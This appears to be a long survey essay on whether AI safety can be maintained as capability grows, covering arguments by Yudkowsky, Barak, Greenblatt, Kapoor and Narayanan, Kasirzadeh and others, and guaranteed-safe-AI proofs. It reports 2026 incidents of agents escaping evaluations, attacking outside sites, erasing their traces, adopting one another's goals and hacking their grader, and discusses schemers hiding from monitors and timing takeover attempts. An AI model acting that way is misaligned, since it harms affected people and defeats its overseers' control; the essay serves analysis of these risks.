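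Yampolskiy's forecast could still be right. If the gap between AI and its overseers makes each upgrade riskier than the last, safety will not last long. Yampolskiy says he often hears the reply that later AI systems will make later upgrades safer, but he does not consider it a real counterargument. A reader of *Designing for perpetual control* argues more carefully that greater intelligence brings both greater risks and a greater ability to deal with them, and that the balance is very uncertain.

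The reply succeeds only if better AI reduces the risk of each upgrade faster than greater capability increases it. The early experiments in automated repair show that AI can reduce some risks. But Engels and colleagues estimated that oversight in their games would succeed less often as the supervised systems became stronger. Both results come from systems far below superintelligence, so they are weak evidence about which effect will be larger.

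Koçak and colleagues contrast Yampolskiy with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who thinks gradual development and countermeasures will keep catastrophic risks manageable. LeCun expects, for instance, that people's own AI assistants will block manipulation by other AI systems, much as filters block spam. Both men consider human extinction unacceptable and largely agree about what AI can do now, but they disagree about how fast capability will grow and whether people could recover from the resulting failures.

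## Failures that allow no second attempt

People can repair an AI system after a failure only if some of them survive and still control it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argue that sufficiently powerful AI will make such recovery impossible, so continual safety maintenance will fail when it matters most.

### The argument step by step

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky wrote that "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal". He and Soares develop the claim in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which distinguishes the time before AI could kill everyone from the time after. Before, AI is also too weak to resist attempts to change its goals. After, any attempt it made to kill everyone would succeed. The argument runs as follows:

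1. People can learn by trial and error only from errors they survive.
2. If AI keeps improving, some system or group of systems will eventually be able to defeat everyone who might stop it.
3. If such a system is misaligned enough to try, nobody can correct the mistake afterwards.
4. Earlier tests cannot reproduce this situation, because weaker systems have no realistic chance of taking over.
5. Alignment methods must therefore work the first time, in conditions where nobody has tested them.
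6. Engineers rarely manage this without a strong theory of what they are building, and AI developers have no such theory.

An online supplement to the book illustrates the testing problem with a co-worker named Bob. You are considering making Bob the dictator of your country, so you first make him mock dictator of a town. He behaves well, but the townspeople could still beat him up or take the job away, so you learn little about what he would do with an army. The supplement is reproduced in the discussion under *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, a forum essay by Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI.

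Developers could try to trick an AI into believing it can take over, then watch what it does. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this works only if developers know how to put the AI in the same state of mind as a real opportunity would, and that the developers' theory of its mind is itself untested. Models that recognise tests are even harder to trick. The AI may also change greatly as it becomes superintelligent, or build successors that work differently. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to building a space probe. Engineers sometimes get a probe right the first time, but they understand what they are building far better than anyone understands AI.

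The first five steps show that alignment has to carry over to new conditions, but not that it will fail to. One commenter on Barak's essay objects that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. This is a fair reply to an argument based on novelty alone, but an AI that wants power, unlike the machine, has a reason to behave differently once it can win. The argument is therefore strongest if the AI already has hidden goals, and weaker if developers have good grounds for thinking it has none.

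Another commenter describes a danger that can arise without deception. A weak AI whose goals differ slightly from what people want may still be mostly helpful. A much stronger AI with an equally small error could pursue its goals so far that it gets rid of people altogether. In that case, alignment would have carried over perfectly from the weaker AI, but the same degree of alignment would no longer be enough.

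### How trial and error breaks down

John Wentworth's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) gives a wider list of ways this can go wrong. Wentworth reasons that people are good at improving designs by trial and error, so if that works for AI, humanity will probably survive. Most of the danger therefore lies in cases where it does not work. For example, a sudden jump in capability could leave no time for a second design, or an AI with hidden goals could behave so well that nobody sees anything to fix.

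Safety maintenance can also break down without a sudden jump in capability or a scheming AI. Training a model on human approval rewards it for work that looks good, so it may learn to hide problems from the people rating it. GPT-4o's sycophancy was a mild and visible example of training on approval causing unwanted behavior.

Wentworth also imagines a user asking an AI to design a cheap fusion generator that people can build at home. The generator works, and the user publishes the plans without thinking to ask whether the design could easily be turned into a bomb. The AI did exactly what the user asked, and fixing it afterward would not make the plans secret again.

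Wentworth's reasoning is a good guide to where research is most needed, but it does not show how likely these breakdowns are. The breakdowns also need different remedies. More time between models would help after a jump in capability, but it would not by itself reveal a hidden goal or prompt anyone to ask about the bomb.

### Small steps between models

One reply is that capability grows continuously, as OpenAI and Google DeepMind expect, so developers can learn from each model before they face the next. Barak accepts that AI could eventually become powerful enough to cause human extinction, but thinks the story of Bob leaves out most of what would happen first. Many generations of Bob would do the work of an intern, then a junior employee, then a manager, and perhaps later run a town and a province.

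For the disaster to come without warning, all these Bobs would have to hide their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at other tasks. Barak finds this highly unlikely. He expects failures to grow in size, giving people many chances to learn. If humanity fails, he writes, it will have "had many shots and missed them all". He does not predict that people will learn enough.

Barak uses hacking as an example. AI might first match a top expert, then a top team, and later a leading nation state. In 2025, he assumed time horizons were doubling every six months and expected substantial intervals between these stages. With a four-month doubling time, the intervals would be a third shorter.

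MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, which gives an individual researcher's views, objects that "continuous" does not mean slow. In forecasting, progress is continuous if it follows the trend that people would have extrapolated from the past. OpenAI expects AI to start transforming the world within a few years, and the eventual result to differ more from today's world than today's world does from that of the 1500s. Even if people could predict such an upheaval, they might not be able to manage it.

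AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a jump by how many years of earlier progress it delivers at once, and finds no convincing argument for a large one. Even if that is right, continuity may not be reassuring in itself, because AI could improve smoothly but too fast for safety problems to be repaired in time. Shah and colleagues' plan at Google DeepMind allows for this possibility.

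A small step in capability can have large consequences. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Zvi Mowshowitz gives the example of removing the last need for a person in a task. He adds that safety methods may stop working just as failures become more dangerous, because the same ability can cause both. For instance, an agent that learns to cover its tracks becomes harder to monitor and can do more damage before anyone stops it. Mowshowitz still supports releasing models and learning from them for now, provided developers use what they learn partly to decide when to stop.

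MIRI also criticizes the plan to have AI solve alignment. Developers would have to build AI that is capable enough to do this but not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. MIRI points out that nobody knows where either threshold lies or how far apart they are. OpenAI treats the plan as something to test by building more capable systems, but MIRI thinks a company that might kill everyone should first have to show that it will not.

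AI agents that were not capable of takeover have since repaired known alignment failures, so AI can do at least some useful safety work before it becomes that dangerous. Nobody has shown that such agents could also align superintelligence. MIRI is right that trying this with ever stronger models is a poor way to test it if one of them could cause a catastrophe.

### Many systems instead of one

Barak argues in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* that even if a powerful AI turns hostile, other systems may be able to stop it, because the damage it can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's. He gives the example of North Korea, which might have ruled the world 200 years ago with its present weapons but is now poor and isolated because other countries are stronger.

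Barak simplifies by measuring intelligence as computing power, divided between attack and defence. Greater intelligence helps both sides, so he expects civilisation to hold as long as defenders keep a large enough advantage. He also argues that very large attacks are disproportionately difficult, since killing a thousand people in one terrorist attack is much harder than killing the same number in many smaller ones. He concedes that a single superintelligence bent on destroying humanity would succeed if there were no others to oppose it.

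In its responses to critics, the philosophy paper *AI Survival Stories* questions the comparison with countries. Countries deter one another because they have roughly comparable power, but humans may be unable to deter a far more powerful AI. This is a strong objection to relying on human threats, but a weaker one to Barak's proposal, in which aligned superintelligences do much of the defending and could match the attacker.

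The proposal's greater weakness is that the defenders may fail together. Suppose there are five equally powerful AI systems, and defence fails if at least three turn hostile. If each has an independent 10% chance of turning hostile, the chance that defence fails is about 0.9%. An additional 5% chance of a shared flaw that turns all five hostile raises the total to almost 6%. Adding more systems would reduce the risk from independent failures but not the risk from a shared flaw. Shared flaws are plausible because developers use similar training methods. Barak agrees that if all the AI systems running the world's infrastructure turned malicious at once, they could do unlimited damage.

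A balance of power also requires the defenders to keep up with the most capable system, even if its developer has not released it. Barak accepts that it would be risky for one developer to have no competitors and use its AI only internally. Competition reduces that risk but gives more developers the chance to build a hostile system.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that there will be a single dangerous threshold. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to transformative technologies such as electricity and the internet, and reject the view of it as a separate, superintelligent species. In a later essay, they argue that AGI is not a milestone, because no capability threshold will lead to sudden effects.

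The argument rests on the difference between having a capability and using it widely. Companies have to build products, reorganise work and deal with regulation before a new ability changes the economy. Real-world testing also takes time. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), a conversation between Narayanan and the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, Cotra summarises Narayanan's view that developers of products such as self-driving cars have to wait for failures on the road before they can learn from them. People may also not want to be test subjects.

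Slow adoption gives society time to find faults while AI still has little power, but it does not slow attackers. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this in a May 2026 essay on government intervention. For deliberate misuse, they rely instead on making society more resilient through widely spread defences. They think this is sturdier than trying to keep dangerous AI out of everyone's hands, because that policy depends on a single barrier and rivals can match the best models within months.

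The 2026 attacks by AI agents were a harder test for this view. The agents in the Hugging Face attack broke out during an evaluation, so slow business adoption offered no protection. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admit that they paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking.

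Kapoor and Narayanan nevertheless argue that the incidents support what they call the continuity hypothesis. The agents' behaviour became widely known while the agents were still far from causing serious harm, and they were bad at hiding their traces. The public also reacted fiercely to fairly small damage. Kapoor and Narayanan say that known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. They are cautiously optimistic that control can keep pace with capability if companies invest enough in it, and they favour this investment over spending more on alignment.

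80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* (2026) argues that the swarm might have done far more damage if it had chosen a more important target with weaker security, such as a hospital or bank. Later reports described agents attacking a German wiki, a gym booking website and an Australian government healthcare site, again without significant damage. Developers have already trained much more capable systems, so the small losses so far are weak evidence about future losses.

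Both readings fit the facts. The incidents show that misbehaving AI can give warnings well before it can take over, but they do not show that later systems will also do so. Controls that would have stopped these agents might not stop more capable ones.

### Where the sides part

A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book lists three questions that the book leaves open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would win, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. Much of the dispute over maintenance concerns the third question and depends on the disagreements below. The observations in the table should change how confident people are, though they would not prove either side right.

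| Disagreement | Evidence that repair can continue | Evidence that it will fail |
|---|---|---|
| How abrupt the change will be | Each model lands close to the trend, and developers have time to test it before the next | A model gains a dangerous ability that tests of the previous one gave no reason to expect |
| Whether weaker systems' faults resemble stronger ones' | Developers predict the next model's faults in advance and are usually right | A method that worked on several models suddenly stops working |
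| Whether a failing system will show itself early | Clumsy attempts to escape or gain power come to light while the damage is small | Inspection finds long-running deception that tests and monitors had missed |

A slower transition would matter even to people who think the danger is real. One commenter on *The Problem*, MIRI's introduction to the extinction argument, thinks that three years of working with near-human AI before superintelligence would make takeover about a third as likely. This is a personal estimate, but it illustrates why the length of that period can matter more than whether capability grows smoothly.

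Smooth growth in capability also does not guarantee smooth changes in safety, as *Continuity Assumptions*, a forum post on this dispute, points out. A recent example is GPT-6 Astra, whose written reasoning is much less useful to monitors than its predecessor's. But OpenAI noticed the change by testing for it, so the example is evidence both that methods can fail abruptly and that developers can catch the failure.

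The hardest disagreement is over early warnings. Suppose a misaligned AI attempts a takeover only when it believes its chance of success has reached *q*. If its estimate is accurate, the attempt fails with probability 1 − *q*. People would then have an 80% chance of surviving to learn from the attempt if the AI acted at 20%, but only a 5% chance if it waited for 95%. In either case, its abilities can improve steadily with no change in its visible behaviour until the attempt.

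Developers could try to provoke an earlier attempt by making the AI overconfident. A commenter on Barak's essay imagines an AI whose chance of success rises by one percentage point a day and that will act when it estimates that chance at 23%. If developers make it overestimate that chance by five points, it acts on day 18 instead of day 23. They learn of the danger sooner, but still face an 18% chance that the attempt succeeds.

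Barak thinks this picture overstates AI's patience and oversimplifies its goals. An AI with hidden aims would probably want things other than world domination and misbehave to get them. With many copies running at several companies, some would also make mistakes. An AI that waited for a more powerful successor to act would have to care about the successor's success as if it were its own.

Ryan Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, asks what would happen if AI systems did cooperate in this way. Let *X* be the capability at which scheming AIs can reliably hide, and *Y* the capability at which takeover becomes feasible. If *Y* is far above *X*, researchers can study only the schemers that are bad at hiding, while their methods must work on much better ones. With a doubling time of *T*, the period without visible warnings lasts

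*T* × log₂(*Y*/*X*).

If *T* is four months and *Y* is eight times *X*, this is a year. If takeover becomes feasible before reliable hiding does, people are more likely to see failed takeover attempts first. Greenblatt calls his example relatively pessimistic and thinks researchers will probably be able to study some real schemers. To get around the problem, he suggests creating AIs that do not share one another's goals, because they would be more likely to take risks or accept deals to reveal themselves.

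The agents of July 2026 had not reached *X*. The Peak's *The tech world is getting nervous about AI safety* reports that they erased evidence to avoid detection, but investigators still reconstructed much of what they did. The agents had also adopted one another's goals, which partly supports Greenblatt's concern, though they were working together at the same time rather than waiting for a later generation.

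The July attack is also evidence about a prediction that Daniel Kokotajlo made in reply to Barak in 2025. He did not expect an AI to scheme against its developer, take over its data centre or win its leaders' trust, and do further harm before being caught, at least until an AI could do so successfully. He wrote that he would have been more hopeful about learning to control AI if he had expected several such incidents. OpenAI's agents took control of some of its research systems and attacked outside companies before OpenAI caught them. This is close enough to the scenario he described to count in Barak's favour, but the agents were trying to do well on a test and did not take over a data centre.

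If such incidents became rarer, the two sides would probably interpret the change differently. A co-author of the 2025 study on covert actions warns in the same discussion that visible misbehaviour could fall to zero because models had learned to recognise tests or developers had trained away the symptoms. Another critic of Barak's position wants failure rates near zero before developers go further. Together, these positions would make both high and low failure rates count against maintenance. A better test would use evidence that does not depend on the model's visible behaviour. The critic who wants near-zero failure rates proposes a complete human understanding of GPT-2 Small, a tiny language model from 2019, as one alternative.

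## What today's vulnerabilities say about existential risk

AI agents have attacked outside companies and escaped from their developers' test systems, but the damage so far has been small. Some people see these failures as early signs of an *existential risk*, which *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) defines as the possibility of human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive. Whether they are right depends on how a small failure now could be connected to a far larger one later.

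### The same fault in a more capable system

The most direct connection is Amodei's September 2026 warning about a swarm as misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable. He worried that within 6–12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He expects the possible damage to keep growing if AI becomes more powerful without the necessary guardrails.

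Investigators have observed the misalignment that this argument relies on. The agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the program that graded them. Capability growth is also well documented. At a four-month doubling time, an agent's time horizon would grow eightfold in a year, but nobody knows how much more damage the agent could then do.

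Amodei also assumes that misalignment stays at a similar level, and the evidence on this is mixed. GPT-6 Astra behaved better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's simulated coding work, but completed more unrequested attacks in the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network.

Better precautions could also keep an attack like July's from leading to a future disaster, since the July agents ran without several of the protections OpenAI gave its customers. But an agent got out again in September, after weeks of work on isolation, so it would be unwise to assume better precautions will hold.

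Even a loss of hundreds of billions of dollars would be far from extinction. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) traces recent predictions of extinction to a chain of three claims: AI will improve itself explosively, this will produce superintelligence, and the superintelligence will be lethally misaligned. Amodei's botnet doesn't depend on these claims, because agents could do that kind of damage without being superintelligent. Extinction would require AI that could also defeat everyone who tried to stop it. The July attack is therefore fairly strong evidence that misaligned agents could soon do very expensive damage, but much weaker evidence that they could end civilisation.

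### Harms that build up

Kasirzadeh describes how today's vulnerabilities could contribute to an existential catastrophe even if no single AI system is powerful enough to cause one. Most discussion of existential risk from AI focuses on the *decisive* hypothesis, in which an abrupt event destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Under the *accumulative* hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until it can't recover from a shock it could once have absorbed.

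| | Decisive risk | Accumulative risk |
|---|---|---|
| Source | One misaligned superintelligence | Many AI systems, each causing local disruption |
| How harm spreads | Quickly, through almost every part of society | Through particular links between sectors, such as power and finance |
| How the catastrophe develops | Each gain in the AI's power makes the next one easier | Disruptions reinforce one another and recovery gets harder |
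| Oversight Kasirzadeh proposes | Central controls on advanced AI, as for nuclear weapons | Many bodies that monitor their own sectors and share data |

To illustrate the accumulative hypothesis, Kasirzadeh imagines the world in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible. Criminals have hijacked household devices and use them to attack infrastructure. Governments watch their citizens constantly. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and automated trading has made markets unstable.

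An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power across three continents. Markets crash and people riot. They no longer trust what they see or hear, which makes it harder to restore order. Governments are too busy with their own crises to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

A simple formula captures the main idea. The yearly risk of an unrecoverable collapse is

*P*(collapse) = *P*(severe shock) × *P*(no recovery, given the shock).

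AI could increase existential risk without causing the final disaster, by making society less able to recover from severe shocks. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that such a shock has a 1% chance of happening each year and that society has a 1% chance of failing to recover from it. The yearly risk is 1 in 10,000. If accumulated harms from AI raise the chance of failing to recover to 10%, the risk rises to 1 in 1,000, even though shocks are no more common. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) similarly argues that existing AI systems could raise the risk from other sources, but adds that AI could also help people deal with those risks.

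One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that harm can spread quickly, but societies recovered from most of the disruption, so it is poor evidence for irreversible collapse. Connections between countries can also help with recovery, since a region that still has power can send supplies to one without it.

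Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh considers the complexity realistic and proposes computer simulations and better monitoring to find early warning signs. The plan is sensible, but Kasirzadeh does not try to work out where society's breaking point lies. Until somebody does, the accumulative hypothesis is a plausible reason for concern, but the risk remains unmeasured.

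If the hypothesis is right, repairing ordinary faults reduces existential risk directly, because each repair removes some of the strain on society. But much of the strain in the 2040 story comes from AI that works as its owners intend. A surveillance system that correctly identifies protesters and a program that does a clerk's job well have no faults for their developers to repair. Safety maintenance would help with hijacked devices and some kinds of manipulation, but the rest would require laws and economic policy.

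### What people learn by repairing today's systems

Repairing today's faults might also help people prepare for more dangerous ones. Brookings' 2025 commentary *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* argued that policymakers and researchers should spend most of their effort on more urgent harms, but accepted that work on today's misalignment might provide clues to later existential risks. Its claim that there was "not a shred of evidence" that agents were close to doing AI research is out of date, but the point about clues does not depend on it.

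Amodei thinks this practice has become more valuable. Models in 2023 could not deceive people or carry out attacks to any significant extent, so he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how AI can go wrong.

Much safety work tries to make models resist manipulation by users, which is different from giving them safe goals. A model whose goal is to help people may still be vulnerable to a clever jailbreak. A model with dangerous hidden goals may refuse every harmful request it receives, and blocking more jailbreaks would make it look safer without changing those goals.

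In tests of OpenAI's models, one of these properties has already improved without the other. Astra resisted prompt injections much better than Sol, yet it completed more attacks in the UK institute's simulation, where nobody had to trick it into attacking. Astra's greater skill could explain some of that increase, but its resistance to manipulation did not prevent it. Better resistance to jailbreaks would not have stopped the July attack either, because no user had persuaded the agents to carry it out.

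Resistance to manipulation still matters for existential risk. A superintelligence with good aims would be very dangerous if anyone could trick it into designing a deadly virus. The July agents also adopted goals from one another, so a model that resists manipulation by other AI systems may be better at keeping safe aims once it has them.

The same methods can sometimes help with both today's vulnerabilities and existential risks. The automated researchers that Chen and colleagues tested found training methods that reduced jailbreaks, and others that reduced deception and power seeking. Kasirzadeh cites interpretability, the study of how models reach their outputs. Researchers developed interpretable models partly to address social harms such as discrimination, and related work now examines the internals of models that might pose existential risks. A fix for a particular jailbreak may not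 help against a hidden goal, but the tools used to find and test that fix can still be useful.

Institutional practices may carry over even better from today's vulnerabilities to existential risks. A company that has practised stopping a training run and giving outsiders access can do both again, whether the next problem is a manipulated model or a misaligned one. This preparation helps only if someone notices the problem in time to act.

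Amodei wrote in November that the size of the risks depends heavily on the choices of developers and the societies that govern them, and that good choices can make the risks very small. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* replies that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, apart from the economic and social effects, but that Anthropic's standards remain "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. Both views are consistent with the record so far, which shows that developers can handle current models. The disagreement about later models depends on how much they will differ from current ones.

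### The argument that safety measures make failure worse

In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue that today's safety work might increase existential risk. They ask readers to imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet above the ground and asks for chalk, which will help her climb higher but will not stop her from falling. It would be wrong to give her the chalk, because she may die if she falls from higher up, whereas without it she will only break a few bones.

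The philosophers apply the same reasoning to AI, using four premises:

1. AI will certainly have a safety failure.
2. The more powerful people expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse they should expect the outcome to be.
3. Safety measures increase the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. People should not do something if they expect it to make things worse.

If all four are true, people should not provide AI safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues define a "failure" as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, so the incidents of 2026 fall far short. They present the argument as a puzzle, in which apparently sound reasoning leads to a conclusion that is hard to believe. But they find the argument surprisingly hard to refute.

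An optimist would reject the first premise because safety might improve faster than danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues reply that safety always depends on fallible people and equipment. They add that near-perfect safety requires precision that causing harm does not. Even if AI strengthened attack and defence equally, attack would occasionally get ahead by chance, and the later this happened, the greater the damage would be.

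These are good reasons to expect safety to be difficult, but they do not make failure certain, because the risk of each upgrade could fall fast enough for safety to last. Cappelen and colleagues themselves deny that the worst outcome is certain. They suggest that a superintelligence might ignore humans as humans mostly ignore ants.

The argument also depends on what happens after the first failure. A climber with broken bones stops climbing, but AI companies might carry on after a disaster. Suppose that an early failure would do damage *D*₁ and a later one *D*₂. Without safety measures, the early failure happens, and there is a chance *r* that it leads people to prevent the later one. With safety measures, people avoid the early failure but still face a chance *q* of the later one. Safety measures increase the expected damage only if

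*q* × *D*₂ > *D*₁ + (1 − *r*) × *D*₂,

which is the same as

*q* + *r* > 1 + *D*₁/*D*₂.

If the later failure would be 100 times as bad and is certain despite the safety measures (*q* = 1), the measures do harm whenever *r* is above 1%. If they reduce *q* to 90%, they do harm only when *r* is above 11%, and if they reduce it to 50%, only when *r* is above 51%. Cappelen and colleagues are therefore right that the argument can hold despite some doubt about the first premise. But the more effective the safety measures are, the more likely it has to be that an early disaster would lead people to prevent the later one.

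Cappelen and colleagues come close to this problem with an example about a terrorist who plans to destroy a village, then a town, then a city. Saving the village makes the first successful attack larger, but if nothing can save the town or the city, saving the village is still right. They accept this, but reply that the AI case is less clear, since losing the village might lead the town to take more precautions and survive.

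That reply fits badly with the rest of their argument. When other critics suggest that people could learn from failures, Cappelen and colleagues answer that fallible people and organisations would learn too slowly. The extra precautions that save the town are also safety measures, which people should avoid if their argument is right.

The argument is more persuasive as a warning about particular measures. Cappelen and colleagues point out that if AI seems safe, it will attract more funding and may become dangerous sooner. Something similar can happen when a developer gives a better-behaved model riskier work, as Anthropic illustrated by comparing its model to a mountaineering guide. Other measures both prevent failures and limit the damage from them. Handles fixed to the rock would help the climber go higher, but she could also grab one as she fell, and Cappelen and colleagues agree that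 climbing with them could be a great idea.

*AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, Tamlyn Hunt's opinion piece in Scientific American, makes a version of this case for general readers. Hunt thinks imperfect safety work encourages irresponsible development because people assume that somebody will find a solution in time. He concludes that the world should pause the development of the most advanced AI, rather than abandon safety research and wait for a small disaster. Roman Yampolskiy told Hunt that safety research might raise the chance of success from 1% to 2%. If everyone's life were at stake, that increase would be well worth having, unless the research also brought the danger closer.

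### Whether warnings about extinction distract from present harms

Near-term and existential risks may also compete for attention. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) quotes a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports a UK House of Lords warning that exaggerated fears must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. It adds that when wealthy countries treat extinction as the most important risk, they can overlook people in poorer countries who are already suffering.

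Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings about existential risk from AI make the public less concerned about its present harms. Their three online experiments in 2024 had 10,800 participants: 3,000 in the United States in the first, 1,500 each in the United States and the United Kingdom in the second, and 4,800 in the United States in the third.

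One group of participants read five headlines with short introductions about existential risks, another read five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third read five about AI's benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these outcomes were, or how much impact they would have.

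The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The table shows how the same headlines changed their ratings of immediate harms. The *p*-values are adjusted for the large number of comparisons, and researchers usually treat a *p* below 0.05 as statistically significant.

| Rating of immediate harms | Change in an earlier study | Change in the third study |
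|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 (*p* < 0.01) | +0.12 (*p* = 0.22) |
| Likelihood (1–10) | +0.36 (*p* = 0.37) | +0.07 (*p* = 0.71) |
| Impact if they happened (1–10) | −0.42 (*p* = 0.051) | +0.11 (*p* = 0.67) |

The fall of 0.42 in the second study comes closest to showing distraction, but it narrowly missed statistical significance and did not recur in the larger third study. People in the third study also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. Hoes and Gilardi report no consistent evidence of distraction. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* cites their result to support the broader claim that concern about one AI risk rarely reduces concern about another.

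The experiment measured people's views after they read a few headlines, but critics often worry more about how governments and funders spend their limited time and money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction. It cites work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues arguing that influential plans for governing AI can make documented social and environmental harms less visible, and it treats the effects on funding and regulation as an open question.

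Warnings about extinction became much more prominent in 2023, and the evidence on whether they drew support away from work on present harms is mixed. In August, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. The US government's executive order on AI that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. A few days later, three of the four discussions of risk at the UK's AI Safety Summit concerned subjects related to existential risk. These examples are evidence against a general collapse in support for work on present harms, but they cannot show what would have happened without the warnings.

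*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers how talk of extinction might distract people from AI's current harms. One suggestion is that such talk creates hype and draws investment into AI. The paper offers what it considers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT caused the investment, which then led to more concern about extinction. But it accepts that warnings could distract people if they concern only imaginary future systems and explicitly play down current harms. Technology executives could also distract people by opposing regulation and promising to regulate themselves.

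Safety teams face a similar choice, because time they spend on biased answers can't go toward looking for hidden goals. The conflict is smaller when the same work helps with both problems, as better monitoring might. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues against a sharp boundary between catastrophic risks and other harms, and *Big Bang, Low Bar* recommends studying short-term and long-term risks together.

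Talking about present harms may win more support for work on existential risk than talking about extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report that messages about extinction have not produced sustained public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find exponential growth hard to grasp. Public concern rises more when messages deal with jobs, relationships and mental health.

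## Establishing safety before a capable system is built

Continual safety maintenance fixes faults after someone has noticed them. This approach fails if the first serious failure leaves nobody able to make repairs, so some researchers want to establish that an AI is safe before anyone relies on it. They hope to prove mathematically that it will stay within limits, or to build it without goals of its own. Developers have mostly chosen less demanding measures. They decide in advance which abilities require which safeguards, and OpenAI has begun to require a written argument that a training run is safe.

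### Proving that an AI stays within limits

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) argues that tests alone cannot justify high confidence in a powerful AI. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, for example, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. The paper compares AI to bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and a better theory of engineering later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. But engineers developed that theory partly by studying collapsed bridges, so the example also supports learning from survivable failures.

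The paper's proposal, *guaranteed safe AI*, has three parts:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world.
- A *safety specification* states mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* proves that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right, or puts an upper limit on the chance that it does not.

For a small example, suppose an AI controls the water level in a tank. Each minute it adds *u* litres, between 0 and 10, and people use *w* litres, between 2 and 6. If the tank holds *x* litres now, the world model is

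*x*(next) = *x* + *u* − *w*.

The safety specification says that the tank must always hold between 20 and 100 litres. The verifier therefore allows the AI to add *u* litres only if the tank stays above the lower limit when people use the most water and below the upper limit when they use the least:

26 − *x* ≤ *u* ≤ 102 − *x*.

The AI must add at least 6 litres when the tank holds 20, and may add at most 2 when it holds 100. Every safe level has at least one permitted amount, and adding any permitted amount leads to another safe level, so the tank stays within its limits forever.

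This is a proof by induction, like the Shanghai researchers' argument about upgrades, but here people can check both hypotheses. The proof holds regardless of the AI's capability or goals, because the verifier checks each action. A guarantee of this kind would not need updating as AI capability grows. The operator could replace the AI with a far more capable one and keep the same proof, provided that the new AI could still affect the water only through the valve.

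The proof is only as good as the world model. If a pipe bursts and drains 15 litres a minute, the tank can run dry while the AI follows every rule. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple bound for such errors. If the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step, a proven property holds in the real world for *n* steps with probability at least

(1 − *ε*)^*n*.

With a one-in-a-million chance of error each minute, the guaranteed probability falls to about 59% after a year.

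Designers can reduce this problem by building more cautious assumptions into the model. The tank model assumes a range for how much water people will use instead of predicting the amount. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour in the same way, since nobody can predict it exactly. But if the range is too wide, such as 0 to 100 litres a minute, no action passes the check and the AI can do nothing.

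### Specifying harm in an open world

With a good world model, someone would still have to specify what counts as safe. The rule for the tank does not cover whether the water is clean, and the designer of a general assistant would have to think of far more than that.

Dalrymple and colleagues consider a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm depends on many facts about the person and the world, so the specification would need an extremely detailed world model. Designers could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but then they would need a reliable way to read its beliefs. People also disagree about what counts as harm in borderline cases.

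One way round this is to find a substitute that is easier to define. For an AI that designs medicines, the specification could limit how dangerous its molecules are. Substitutes like this work well for a narrow tool, but a general agent can do damage in ways its designers did not list.

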